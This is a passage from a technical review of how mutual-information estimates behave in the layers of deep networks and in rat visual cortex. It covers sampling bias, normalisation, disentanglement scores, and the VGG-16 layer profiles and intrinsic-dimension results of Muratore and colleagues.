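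This recommendation does not apply to single units. The procedure shuffles the responses of different neurons to the same stimulus, which removes the correlations between them, and then uses the shuffled data to cancel most of the bias. One unit with one activation per image has no such correlations, so the terms it adds and subtracts are identical and the estimate does not change. For layer profiles, only how well the general corrections perform on their own matters.

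In 2003 Liam Paninski proved that the common estimators can converge to a wrong value, even with unlimited data, if the number of bins grows in proportion to the number of samples. For example, with 3.75 images per cell, the first-order bias is 0.17 bits for a 20 × 20 table with 1,500 images, 0.18 for a 40 × 40 table with 6,000, and 0.19 for an 80 × 80 table with 24,000. Subtracting it leaves an error of about 0.01 bits each time. The random scatter keeps shrinking as the tables grow, so the usual confidence intervals become very narrow around a wrong value. Paninski concluded that some estimates are probably biased even after correction. More images reduce the bias only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of images.

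### Checking the published designs

The next table applies the simple formula to three studies. For VGG-16, it includes different assumptions about how many values the corner and category variables had, because the main text of Muratore and colleagues' paper does not specify this.

| Measurement | Activation or response bins | Feature values | Samples | Samples per feature value | First-order bias (bits) |
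|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, luminosity or contrast | 20 | 20 | 1,500 | 75 | 0.17 |
| VGG-16, orientation | 20 | 20 | 500 | 25 | 0.52 |
| VGG-16, corner, if 20 × 20 values | 20 | 400 | 400 | 1 | 13.7 |
| VGG-16, corner, if order is ignored | 20 | 190 | 400 | 2 | 6.5 |
| VGG-16, category, if 1,000 labels | 20 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| VGG-16, category, if 30 labels | 20 | 30 | 1,500 | 50 | 0.26 |
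| Cartoon birds, direction | 10 | 4 | about 2,500 | about 625 | 0.008 |
| Rat neurons, which picture | 3 | 230 | about 6,100 | about 26 | 0.05 |

Having too few images matters least in the cartoon-bird study by Jaffe and colleagues. They used only the test images in which the central bird faced a different way from the others, about half of the 5,000. They mention no correction for bias in their description of the method, but a bias of 0.008 bits is only 0.4% of the 2 bits of uncertainty among four equally common directions.

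In the rat study by Tafazoli and colleagues, a bias of 0.05 bits would be nearly as large as the total information of the median LL neuron, 0.06 bits. With 23 luminance bins, only 0.005 bits of that bias would be in the luminance term. The rest would be in the luminance-independent term and would exceed the term itself, which is about 0.03 bits. The rising share of luminance-independent information therefore depends heavily on an accurate correction, but 26 trials per picture are plenty for three response bins.

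The VGG-16 analysis uses 75 images per feature value for luminosity and contrast, which is also well above the 20 that the rule of thumb requires. Orientation has an average of 25 images per value, which is close to the minimum. Because equal-width bins do not hold equal numbers of images, some orientations may have fewer than 20.

The corner measurement would be far outside the valid range if each of the two orientations had 20 bins, because the formula would then give 13.7 bits, and the limit for 20 activation bins is 4.3 bits. Ignoring the order of the two orientations reduces the number of pairs to 190, which still gives 6.5 bits. Some pairs may never occur, which would lower these figures, but the Bayesian count cannot be used to identify them from so few images. A single image occupies one bin whether 2 bins are possible or 20, so it contains no information about $R_x$. A much coarser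 corner variable, with about 20 pairs of orientations, would put the measurement back at the edge of the valid range.

The category measurement has the same problem if the 1,500 photographs came at random from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. About 780 categories would be present, many with only one photograph. For a unit with evenly spread activations and no relation to category, the plug-in estimate would average about 3.2 bits instead of zero. A correction based on occupied bins would remove only 0.3 bits, while the formula for a full table would remove 9.1 and leave an impossible −5.9. In that case, the published category scores would be unreliable as absolute amounts.

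The information estimates would be much more reliable with fewer categories. The validation set contains 50 photographs of each category, so 1,500 photographs must come from at least 30 of the original categories. With exactly 30, the bias is 0.26 bits and the correction should work. By the rule of thumb, the limit is about 75 categories. The paper's separate test with linear classifiers used ten selected categories, but those contain only 500 validation photographs, so the information measurement must have used more categories or additional images.

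### How bias can create a layer profile

The bias grows with the number of bins that the activations fill, so it can differ between layers and distort the shape of the profile. An equal bias in every layer would be less of a problem, because it would only raise the whole profile. Suppose that the units of an early layer fill all 20 bins, those of a deep layer fill only 8, and none of them has any relation to brightness. With 1,500 images, the bias is 0.17 bits in the early layer and 0.06 bits in the deep one, so an uncorrected profile would show a clear loss of information even though neither layer carries any about brightness. With 500 images, the false decline would run from 0.52 bits to 0.19.

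The bias can also hide a real difference between units. In the example with 5 possible bins per brightness level, it may add only 0.03 bits to the estimate for a highly informative unit but 0.17 bits to the estimate for an uninformative one, which makes the distance between them in the profile too small.

A correction based on the bins that are possible removes most of this distortion, but long-tailed activations are difficult even with 1,500 images. The earlier unit had 1,485 photographs in its first two bins and the other 15 in bins of their own. If that unit has no relation to brightness, the bias in its estimated information is about 0.05 bits, mostly from the 15 isolated photographs. Counting only occupied cells gives a correction of 0.01 bits, and treating all 400 cells as possible gives 0.17. The Bayesian count should give a correction between these. If deep layers have longer tails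 than early ones, the error of the correction can also vary with depth.

The comparison with a random network uses the same photographs and feature variable, but the two networks' activations may fill different numbers of bins. A random unit that adds many weakly related inputs tends to have a bell-shaped distribution of activations, whereas a trained unit may respond strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest. The random unit could therefore get a higher uncorrected score even if neither unit carried any information. Muratore and colleagues found less contrast and orientation information in the deep layers of the trained network than in the random one, and a difference in bias would shift the scores in the same direction. Their correction makes bias a less likely explanation for contrast, where images are plentiful, than for orientation.

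Shuffled labels are a better check on this error. Shuffling leaves each unit's activations unchanged, including the number of bins they fill and the length of their tails. A researcher can compute a shuffled score for every unit and plot a second profile from these scores. If the shuffled profile falls with depth as steeply as the original one, the decline may be entirely bias. If it is flat and close to zero, bias is unlikely to explain the original profile's shape. The check takes little compute because it requires no further passes through the network. It is less exact for informative units, where the shuffled score is usually higher than the actual bias.

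Repeating a measurement does not protect against the bias from too few images if every run uses the same number of images. Muratore and colleagues repeated their measurements five times with new units, new images and, for the random network, new weights. The error bars were very small, so the averages hardly depended on the particular sample, but the bias was present in all five runs. For a unit unrelated to the image property and a 20 × 20 table, the plug-in estimate from 1,500 images varies by only about 0.013 bits around its average of 0.19. Averaging over 250 units reduces this variation to less than 0.001 bits if the units vary independently. A run with twice as many images would be more informative because it should roughly halve the bias without changing the true information.

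Adding images is also the most direct remedy, and it is far easier with a network than when recording from anaesthetised rats. With all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, the bias for luminosity falls to 0.005 bits. Keeping the same share of photographs for the corner analysis would leave about 13,300, or 33 for each of 400 pairs of orientations if they were evenly spread, and the first-order bias would be 0.41 bits. With 1,000 categories, each would have 50 photographs, and the bias would be 0.27 bits. The corner and category measurements would then both have more images per feature value than activation bins, which is where the Panzeri-Treves correction works.

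## Normalising the estimate and averaging over units

How much a given number of bits is worth depends on how much uncertainty there was to begin with. If photographs fill 20 luminosity bins evenly, the uncertainty about luminosity is 4.32 bits, and a unit that carries 1 bit removes nearly a quarter of it. With 1,000 equally common categories, the uncertainty is 9.97 bits, and 1 bit removes only a tenth. Muratore and colleagues therefore divide each unit's information by the entropy of the feature before they average over the layer:

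$$U(X|Y) = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(X)} = 1 - \frac{H(X|Y)}{H(X)}$$

Statisticians call this ratio the uncertainty coefficient, or Theil's U. It is 0 if the activation and the feature are independent, and 1 if the activation determines the feature.

A value of 0.1 means that knowing the unit's activation removes, on average, 10% of the uncertainty about the feature, not that the unit identifies 10% of the images. For a balanced yes/no label and a unit that errs equally often in both directions, 0.1 corresponds to guessing right 68% of the time instead of 50%. For 20 equally likely luminosity levels, as much uncertainty remains as if there were about 15 levels. For 1,000 equally likely categories, as much remains as if there were about 500.

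The ratio makes a luminosity score and a category score easier to compare, but not fully comparable, because the entropy of a continuous feature depends on its bins. If luminosity and activation follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, their mutual information approaches 1.2 bits as the bins get smaller, while the entropy of luminosity keeps growing. The ratio for the same unit is therefore at most 0.28 with 20 equally filled bins and about 0.16 with 200.

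Equal-width bins cause a further problem because the entropy then also depends on how the feature is distributed in each layer. Suppose that most small patches have almost no contrast, so that contrast has an entropy of 2 bits in an early layer and 3.5 bits in a deep one. Units that carry 0.35 bits in both layers would have normalised values of 0.18 in the early layer and 0.10 in the deep one, so the profile would fall although the information had not changed. Plotting the feature's entropy for each layer would reveal this problem, and using equally filled feature bins would prevent it. The rat study used such bins, so the entropy of luminance was 4.52 bits for every neuron. Normalising would therefore change the luminance medians to about 0.02 in V1 and 0.007 in LL without changing the shape of the profile.

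### Scores that cannot reach 1

A unit cannot carry more information than the entropy of its own activation, so the ratio can never exceed $H(Y)/H(X)$. This ceiling is often far below 1:

| Activation | Entropy of the activation (bits) | Ceiling for 20 luminosity levels | Ceiling for 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equally filled bins | 4.32 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 20 equal-width bins, long-tailed unit described earlier | 1.11 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
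| on/off, on for half of the images | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| on/off, on for 10% of the images | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| on/off, on for one category in 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The last row describes a perfect detector. A layer of 1,000 such units, one for each category, would identify every image correctly and have an average normalised category score of 0.001. For the rat neurons, with three response bins and 23 luminance bins, the maximum normalised score is 0.35.

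Longer-tailed activations in deeper layers can lower a profile on their own. A researcher can check for this by computing the ceiling, $H(Y)/H(X)$, for each unit and plotting the average beside the profile. If luminosity scores fall by 80% while the average ceiling falls by 10%, the ceiling is unlikely to be the reason for the drop.

### Other denominators

Dividing by something other than the feature's entropy would remove some of these ceilings, but it would also change what the score measures. With 20 equally likely brightness levels, for example, an on/off unit that is on only for the two brightest levels carries 0.47 bits, while a graded unit that fills 20 activation bins evenly carries 0.60 bits.

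| Denominator | Question it answers | On/off unit | Graded unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the feature | How much of the uncertainty about brightness does the activation remove? | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Entropy of the activation | How much of the activation's variation is related to brightness? | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Smaller of the two | How close is the information to its upper limit? | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Mean of the two | How nearly do brightness and activation determine each other? | 0.20 | 0.14 |

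The activation entropy is the right denominator for showing that the on/off unit responds only to brightness. But the graded unit carries more information about brightness, and it ranks higher only in the first row.

The same reversal can occur when researchers compare groupings of data. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, studied algorithms that divide a network into communities. Researchers usually score these algorithms by the mutual information between the communities found and the true ones, divided by the mean of their entropies. This denominator depends on the algorithm's output, so an algorithm can score higher merely because its output has lower entropy. They show that dividing by the entropy of the true grouping is the only normalisation that gives a perfect match a score of 1 and always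 preserves the ranking by unnormalised mutual information.

In a layer profile, the feature corresponds to the true grouping and the activation to the algorithm's output, so the argument supports Muratore and colleagues' choice. But the argument assumes that every candidate is scored against the same true grouping. This holds for category but not for luminosity, because each unit has its own patch and therefore its own $H(X)$. For luminosity, dividing by the feature's entropy can still change the ranking of units and layers.

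Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) give a more practical reason for the same choice in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*. Dividing by the entropy of a discrete feature avoids two problems with the entropy of a continuous activation, which depends on the activation's scale and can be negative.

### Adjusting for chance

Normalising does not remove the error caused by using too few images. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) assigned data points to groups at random and compared these random groupings with a fixed "true" grouping. The average normalised score rose with the number of random groups, most clearly when there were few data points per group. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* derives this bias mathematically and finds it especially strong when there are more groups than in the true grouping.

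A unit with 20 activation bins and a yes/no label fits that description, but with 1,500 photographs and a balanced label, the error is only about 0.01. The error is much larger with 1,000 categories. If 1,500 photographs were drawn at random from all 1,000 categories, the observed entropy of the labels would average about 9.4 bits. An unrelated unit appears to carry 3.2 bits, so its uncorrected normalised score would be 0.34.

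Vinh and colleagues subtract the information expected by chance, $E$, from both the numerator and the upper limit. They use limits that treat the two groupings alike, but the formula works in the same way with the feature's entropy:

$$U_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\hat{I} - E}{H(X) - E}$$

They calculate $E$ as the average over all random pairings that leave the group sizes unchanged. This is exactly the value that repeated shuffling of the labels approaches, and their formula gives it without any shuffling. If an activation bin holds $n_a$ of the $N$ images and a feature bin holds $n_b$, the probability that they share $n$ images is

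$$P(n) = \binom{n_b}{n}\binom{N-n_b}{n_a-n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n_a}$$

Multiplying each $P(n)$ by the information the cell would contribute, $\frac{n}{N}\log_2\frac{Nn}{n_a n_b}$, and adding the products over all $n$ and all cells gives $E$.

For luminosity, where chance contributes about 0.19 bits, an uncorrected estimate of 0.62 bits gives a plain ratio of 0.14 and an adjusted ratio of 0.10. For the 1,000 categories, an uncorrected estimate of 3.5 bits gives a plain ratio of 0.37 and an adjusted ratio of 0.05. A unit that determines the feature completely still scores 1, because the adjustment subtracts the same amount from the numerator and the denominator. Subtracting the shuffled average from the numerator alone would lower that unit's score below 1.

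Jerdee and colleagues object that random pairings produce nearly uniform tables, unlike the tables for informative units. They prefer reduced mutual information, which is based on the number of bits needed to send the feature values to someone who already knows the activations. The receiver also needs the table of counts. The usual formula leaves out the bits needed to send this table, and the reduced measure includes them. The difference is greatest when every image has its own activation bin. The table then reveals all the feature values, so the usual normalised information is 1 for any property, whereas the reduced measure is 0 if the feature values are equally common.

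In their tests on simulated networks, the adjusted and reduced measures gave fairly similar results, while the traditional measure often favoured an algorithm that found far too many communities. Dividing the uncorrected information by the entropy of the true grouping made this worse, because the usual denominator happens to penalise excessively fine groupings. Using $H(X)$ as the denominator therefore makes it more important to correct the numerator.

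### What the average over units hides

The average for a layer can be the same whether many units each carry a little information or a few carry a lot. For example, a layer with 250 sampled units averages 0.04 if every unit has a normalised score of 0.04, or if 10 units score 0.76 and the other 240 score 0.01.

| Summary | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.04 | 0.01 |
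| 95th percentile | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 99th percentile | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Units above 0.5 | 0 | 10 |

The median describes the typical unit, not the 10 informative ones. The 95th percentile misses them too, because they make up only 4% of the layer. A histogram of all 250 scores would show both groups and takes no extra computation, since calculating the mean already requires every score.

The highest scores in a histogram are partly due to chance. An unrelated unit's luminosity score varies randomly by about 0.013 bits, or 0.003 after normalising, so the highest score among 250 uninformative units would be close to 0.01 even after a perfect correction for the average bias. The scores in layer B are far above 0.01, but a tail that ended there would not be evidence that any unit was informative. Shuffling the labels gives the tail expected by chance for each layer.

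Repeated samples also give some information about the distribution. In fresh samples of 250 units from a layer like B, the number of highly informative units would typically vary by about three, and the mean by about 0.009, nearly a quarter of its value. The very small error bars in Muratore and colleagues' profiles are therefore evidence against a layer as concentrated as B. They are weaker evidence against layers whose highly informative units are rarer. If one unit in 1,000 is highly informative, a sample of 250 contains none 78% of the time.

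The rat and network profiles also use different averages. Tafazoli and colleagues reported the median information of their neurons, in bits, whereas Muratore and colleagues reported the mean of the normalised scores. If most neurons in LL had become less informative about luminance while a few became much more so, the median would have fallen even if the mean had not. The profiles can still show the same trend, but the heights of their curves are not comparable.

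A smaller choice is whether to normalise before or after averaging. Muratore and colleagues normalise each unit's score first. If one unit carries 0.2 bits about a feature with an entropy of 1 bit, and another carries 0.2 bits about a feature with an entropy of 4 bits, the mean of the two ratios is 0.125. Dividing the total information by the total entropy gives 0.08. Normalising first gives extra weight to units whose patches hardly vary.

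### Counting inactive units

Jaffe and colleagues left silent units out of their averages, which therefore describe only the units in use. Counting silent units as zeros gives the average for the whole layer, and this can change how layers rank. Suppose 40% of the units in one layer are silent and the rest average 0.10, so the average for the whole layer is 0.06. A second layer with no silent units and an average of 0.08 ranks below the first if silent units are left out, but above it if they are counted. Reporting the silent fraction lets readers calculate either average.

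Few continuous activations are exactly constant, so excluding units usually requires a threshold. Hsu and colleagues discard a continuous unit if its activations span less than 5% of the largest range among the units, a threshold they describe as heuristic. Mutual information does not depend on scale, so a unit whose range is 4% of the largest may carry as much information as any other. The next layer can multiply its activation by a large weight.

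Still, excluding nearly constant units makes sense when images are scarce. In *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) measured information about the size of simple shapes. On the full set of images, inactive units had normalised scores of at most 0.20. On subsets of as few as 18 images, some reached 0.96, which the researchers attribute to upward bias.

### The mutual information gap

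Hsu, Gupta and their colleagues study disentangled representations, in which each unit varies with just one of the factors that generated the images, such as an object's size or position. Many of the networks in this field are variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced a score for such networks that uses the same normalised information but asks whether one unit stands out for each factor. For $K$ factors $X_1, \dots, X_K$, the mutual information gap is

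$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(X_k;Y_{\text{best}}) - I(X_k;Y_{\text{second}})}{H(X_k)}$$

where $Y_{\text{best}}$ and $Y_{\text{second}}$ are the activations of the two units with the most information about factor $k$. One of their image sets varied the size of a shape in 6 steps, its rotation in 40, and its horizontal and vertical position in 32 each. The entropies therefore ranged from 2.6 to 5.3 bits, and without normalisation rotation would have counted about twice as much as size.

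Chen and colleagues considered averaging only the best unit's score for each factor, but this would reward networks that mix factors or encode them several times. The next table shows the difference with two independent yes/no factors, $a$ and $b$, each coded as 0 or 1. The last column shows MIG-sup, a supplementary score from *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (2020) that takes the gap between each active unit's scores for the two factors.

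| Activations of the units | Average best score | MIG | MIG-sup |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $a+b$ and $a-b$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$, $a$ and $b$ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $a+2b$ and a constant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the second row, the two units together determine both factors, but neither specialises. In the last row, one unit encodes every factor, and the gap is still perfect because no other unit carries information about them. *FAVAE* (2019) encountered this problem in practice and excluded the cases where one unit held all the information. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) explains that the gap measures compactness (only one unit encodes a given factor) but not modularity (a given unit encodes only one factor).

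Hsu and colleagues also criticise the gap for ignoring every score below the second highest. A unit with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for three factors has the same gap, 0.4, as one with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. They instead divide the highest score by the sum of the scores, which gives 0.6 for the first unit and 0.75 for the second. They average this share over units and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which gives InfoM, their measure of modularity. The same calculation for each factor across units gives InfoC, their measure of compactness.

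But shares don't show how much information a unit carries. A unit that scores 0.02 for one factor and 0 for the others gets the same perfect share as a unit that scores 0.9 for one factor and 0 for the others. Gupta and colleagues found a related problem in a network trained on coloured shapes. Its modularity was close to that of their own method, but it had split hue between two units, which scored 0.67 and 0.58, while the best unit in their own method scored 0.89. They therefore also report the highest normalised score for each factor separately, a quantity that Chen and colleagues had decided not to use alone.

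When factors vary together, the estimate needs a different denominator. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) measures the information about one factor with all the others held fixed, and divides it by the uncertainty about that factor that remains once the others are known. This corrects the score of the perfect orientation unit in the earlier set of 100 patches, which fell to 0.72 bits when contrast was held fixed. Only 0.72 bits of uncertainty about orientation remain once the contrast is known, so the unit's normalised score is 1. The unit that responded only to contrast still scores 0.

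The gap remains in use. *GDLAM* (2026) applies it to a model for robots, dividing each continuous variable into 20 equally filled bins. *AlignSAE* (2025) applies it to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a language model's activations as a large set of features. On a task with six concepts, the gap was 0.173 for an autoencoder trained to give each concept its own feature and 0.000 for a standard one. *AlignSAE* attributes the zero gap to information spread over many features, though a zero gap alone doesn't distinguish two equally good features from two useless ones.

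The gap would be a poor substitute for the layer average in a convolutional network like VGG-16. It requires one feature variable for all units, but the luminosity variable differs from unit to unit. All units do share the category variable, but the same filter at two neighbouring positions produces two units with nearly identical scores, so the gap would be close to zero no matter how informative both units were.

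## Information profiles across the layers of VGG-16

In 2022, Muratore and colleagues published layer profiles for VGG-16, a 2014 network design whose layers form a plain chain without the shortcuts of later designs. They compared a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet with a random network. The shapes of the resulting curves and the order of their peaks are more dependable than any single height.

| Property | Trained network | Random network |
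|---|---|---|
| Luminosity | falls with depth, with a very large loss already in layer 1 | falls gradually |
| Contrast | peaks in convolutional layer 3, then falls sharply | lower in the early layers, higher in the deep ones |
| Orientation | peaks in convolutional layer 5, then falls sharply | no such peak, higher in the deep layers |
| Corner | peaks in convolutional layer 5, then falls more slowly and levels off | no such peak |
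| Category | low for about half the depth, rises in the last convolutional layers and jumps in the fully connected ones | no trend |

Muratore and colleagues interpret the order of the peaks as a hierarchy, in which the network uses contrast to find edges and edges to find corners. Orientation peaks later than contrast, which fits this idea, but corners peak in the same layer as orientation. The corner variable includes the dominant orientation, so the two peaks are partly the same result. The rise in orientation information depends on only three layers, the third to the fifth, because the first two were left out. The corner and category scores may also contain errors that the bias correction could not remove.

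It makes sense that information about contrast does not peak in the first layer. A first-layer edge filter responds positively to an edge with its bright side on the right, negatively to the reverse, and hardly at all to an edge at right angles. Overall contrast does not depend on these differences. If $g$ is the filter's response, two rectified copies with opposite signs add up to its absolute value, $\max(g,0) + \max(-g,0) = |g|$. A second-layer unit can add several such pairs for different directions and so measure contrast whatever the edge's direction, which no single first-layer unit can do.

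The trends were largely the same after the rectifier and in other networks of the VGG family. An earlier conference abstract, *Similar reformatting of object manifolds across rat visual cortex* (Muratore, 2022), also covers AlexNet, an older convolutional network. It reports that luminosity information fell steadily with depth, and that training raised contrast information in early layers and lowered it in later ones.

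### Why luminosity information falls in the first layer

Muratore and colleagues explain the early loss of luminosity information by the weights of the trained filters. Let a filter have weights $w_i$ for pixels $x_i$, and let $m$ be the mean brightness of the patch. The activation, apart from a constant, is

$$\sum_i w_i x_i = m\sum_i w_i + \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - m)$$

Mean brightness appears only in the first term on the right. If the weights sum to zero, that term disappears, and brightening every pixel by the same amount does not change the activation. This is true of the Sobel filter and any other edge detector whose positive and negative weights balance. Training tends to produce such filters. To check this, Muratore and colleagues compared the average weights of the first-layer filters in the two networks and found that the trained filters had averages near zero.

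A balanced filter can still carry some information about luminosity. Very dark and very bright patches have little contrast, so they produce activations close to zero, whereas patches of medium brightness can produce larger ones.

For the random network, they argue that the weights in a small filter often have the same sign, so the activation follows brightness. Nine independent weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative, all have the same sign in only one of every 256 filters on average. But the explanation only requires the sum of the weights to be usually well away from zero, and the sum of nine such weights is typically three times as large as a single weight.

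Their explanation for the gradual decline in the random network is less convincing. They point out that the average of many random weights lies closer to zero than the average of a few. This is true, but the formula contains the sum, which grows. For $n$ independent random weights, both terms on the right typically grow with $\sqrt{n}$, so their ratio does not depend on the number of weights. It depends on the photographs. If $V_b$ is the variance of mean brightness between patches and $V_w$ is the average variance within a patch, a typical random filter carries roughly

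$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{V_b}{V_w}\right)$$

bits about luminosity when the values follow bell curves. This gives 1.7 bits if brightness varies ten times as much between patches as within them, and 0.5 bits if the two variances are equal. Large patches contain more variation than small ones, and their averages differ less. The growth of the receptive fields could therefore produce the decline by itself, although this calculation ignores the rectifiers between layers.

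### Networks trained only up to a chosen layer

Comparing a trained network with a random one does not show which layers remove the information, because the deep layers of the two networks receive different inputs. A low score in a deep layer could result from changes in much earlier layers. Muratore and colleagues therefore built hybrid networks, which kept the trained weights up to a chosen layer and had random weights in all later layers. The first random layer receives the same input as the corresponding layer of the fully trained network, so any difference between their scores comes from the weights of that layer.

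For luminosity, the hybrid networks had trained weights up to layer 1, 2 or 3 and random weights after that. The fully trained network scored consistently lower than these hybrids. Trained layers therefore remove more luminosity information from single units than random layers do, even after the large loss in layer 1.

The difference was more striking for contrast, where they switched to random layers after layer 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11. Contrast information kept rising through the random convolutional layers and fell only in the second fully connected layer, whereas in the fully trained network it fell sharply after layer 3.

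The rise probably comes from the rectifier. If the contrast of a patch doubles, the responses of all the edge detectors roughly double too. The rectifier makes these responses positive or zero, so a random weighted sum of them also doubles. As a unit combines more positions, its response depends less on the particular pattern of edges and more on the overall contrast. Random layers can therefore concentrate contrast information in single units without training, so the gap between the hybrids and the trained network includes a gain in the hybrids as well as a loss in the trained network. Contrast is still the best evidence that training removes information about a property from single units, because the trained network's curve falls.

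The results for orientation are mixed. When Muratore and colleagues trained the network only up to layer 5, where orientation information peaks, the information still dropped steeply from layer 6 onward, but in the last layers it remained substantially higher than in the fully trained network. The results for corners were similar but noisier.

Much of the fall in orientation information therefore does not require trained weights in the later layers. Muratore and colleagues suggest that the architecture causes this part of the fall, for example because receptive fields grow. Another likely cause is random mixing. A unit in layer 6 takes input from 9 positions in 256 feature maps, or 2,304 activations. With random weights, it adds the responses of units that prefer many different directions, and the sum has no clear preference. The architecture does not force this mixing, because a filter with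 a single positive weight at its centre would pass on one unit's rectified activation unchanged. However, the score would then refer to the dominant orientation of a larger patch.

These results weaken Muratore and colleagues' claim of "active pruning", meaning that training itself removes the information. They made the claim in the first version of the paper, from May 2022, when they had tested hybrids only for luminosity and contrast. They added the orientation and corner hybrids to the final version, but in its discussion they still describe pruning as "not a trivial byproduct of architectural constraints". The evidence supports this description well for luminosity and contrast. For orientation, the description applies only to the further drop in the late layers, and the evidence for corners is weaker still.

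The hybrids also do not show that the network benefits from losing the information. Muratore and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to simple features may become useless or even harmful in deep layers. The loss could equally be a side effect of units becoming selective for more complex patterns. A unit's information about several independent properties cannot add up to more than the entropy of its activation, so a unit already close to this limit can gain information about one property only by losing some about another. This trade-off does not apply to units far below the limit.

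### Category information and a linear classifier

Even a layer of perfect single-category detectors would have a very low average score, so a clear rise in the fully connected layers suggests that many units distinguish several groups of categories. For example, a unit for one breed of dog may respond more strongly to other breeds than to cars, in which case its graded activation carries information about all of these categories.

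Muratore and colleagues tested whether a group of units would allow a simple readout of category. They chose ten ImageNet categories, each with 250 training and 50 validation images, and sampled 250 units from every layer. They trained linear support vector machines, classifiers that separate categories with flat boundaries placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. Each classifier used the activations of 100 units, and they repeated this for 200 random groups.

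Even with the random network, the classifiers exceeded the chance accuracy of 10% on new images. In about the first half of the layers, accuracy was hardly any higher with the trained network than with the random one. With the trained network, it then rose along with the single-unit category information and became nearly perfect in the fully connected layers.

The classifier receives the same number of units from each layer, but those units cover much less of the photograph in the early layers. In the first layer, 100 units cover at most 900 of the 50,176 pixel positions, or less than 2%, whereas a single unit in the last convolutional layer can depend on most of them. Low accuracy in the early layers could therefore result from the small sample. The random network controls for this because its units have the same receptive fields. The gap between the two networks in the second half of the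 layers is therefore good evidence that training makes categories easier to read out there.

Muratore and colleagues conclude that concentrating category information in single units helps the linear readout. This is plausible, but both curves rise toward the output, and many other properties of the layers change at the same time. The first half of the trained network shows no advantage, but it may still be important for classification, because its edge and texture responses may be essential to later layers without directly helping a linear classifier.

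*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) also found a late change in convolutional networks. It examines which images lie close together in each layer. Each image's neighbours change smoothly through most of the layers, and an ordered grouping appears abruptly near the output. The grouping forms more gradually in a Vision Transformer, a different kind of image-recognition network, so the sharp late rise may depend on the architecture.

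### The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension

Muratore and colleagues also connect their profiles to intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe how a set of points varies locally. A layer of 4,096 units represents each image as a point in 4,096 dimensions, but photographs of a cup on a turntable would trace a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. A common estimator, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest neighbour. Under the method's assumptions, this ratio is typically 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.007 in 100, because in high dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away. For $N$ points with ratios $\mu_i$, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension is $N/\sum_i \ln \mu_i$.

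Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied this method to 14 trained convolutional networks. The estimated dimension generally rose in the early layers and then fell toward the output. In the VGG and residual networks, it peaked at about 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. The last hidden layers had values of only about 12 to 25, and networks with lower values there classified new images more accurately. In an untrained VGG-16, the estimate was almost constant across layers.

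Ansuini and colleagues suspected that the estimated dimension rose in the early layers because the network was removing irrelevant properties such as luminance. They tested this with a small network for handwritten digits, in which the estimate did not rise at first. They added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels. This stretched the set of images along one direction, and the estimated dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% correctly, and its estimate now rose in the early layers before falling. Filters whose weights sum to zero would remove the added brightness exactly, which fits the explanation for the luminosity drop in VGG-16.

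But the estimate may rise even when the true dimension does not. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension cannot increase through a layer that stretches distances by no more than a fixed factor, which includes convolutions, rectifiers and pooling. They also find that the estimates rise and fall with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions, and they consider this a better interpretation of the curves.

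*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) illustrates the problem with a set of points stretched so far along one coordinate that its measured dimension is 1, though its true dimension is higher. The added brightness had the same effect in the digit experiment. The early rise is therefore compatible with a loss of luminosity information but does not prove it. A layer that only made brightness differences 100 times smaller would also raise the estimate, while every exact activation could still carry the same information.

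Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, later found similar rises and falls in dimension with three estimators in four pretrained convolutional networks, but they did not repeat the information profiles. The height of the peak is much less certain than the general shape, because two versions of their method differed there by 100 to 214 dimensions. The shape also depends on the data, since *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* found only a steady fall in convolutional networks trained on its synthetic data.

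### Comparing the layers with rat visual cortex

Muratore and colleagues applied TwoNN to the rat recordings of Tafazoli and colleagues. They averaged each neuron's spike counts over repeated showings of each of the 380 pictures, so every picture became one point for each area. The estimated dimension was lowest in V1, higher in LM, highest in LI and lower again in LL. This order held for every number of neurons they tried. They take this as strong support for the idea that the loss of luminance and contrast information produces the rise in dimension.

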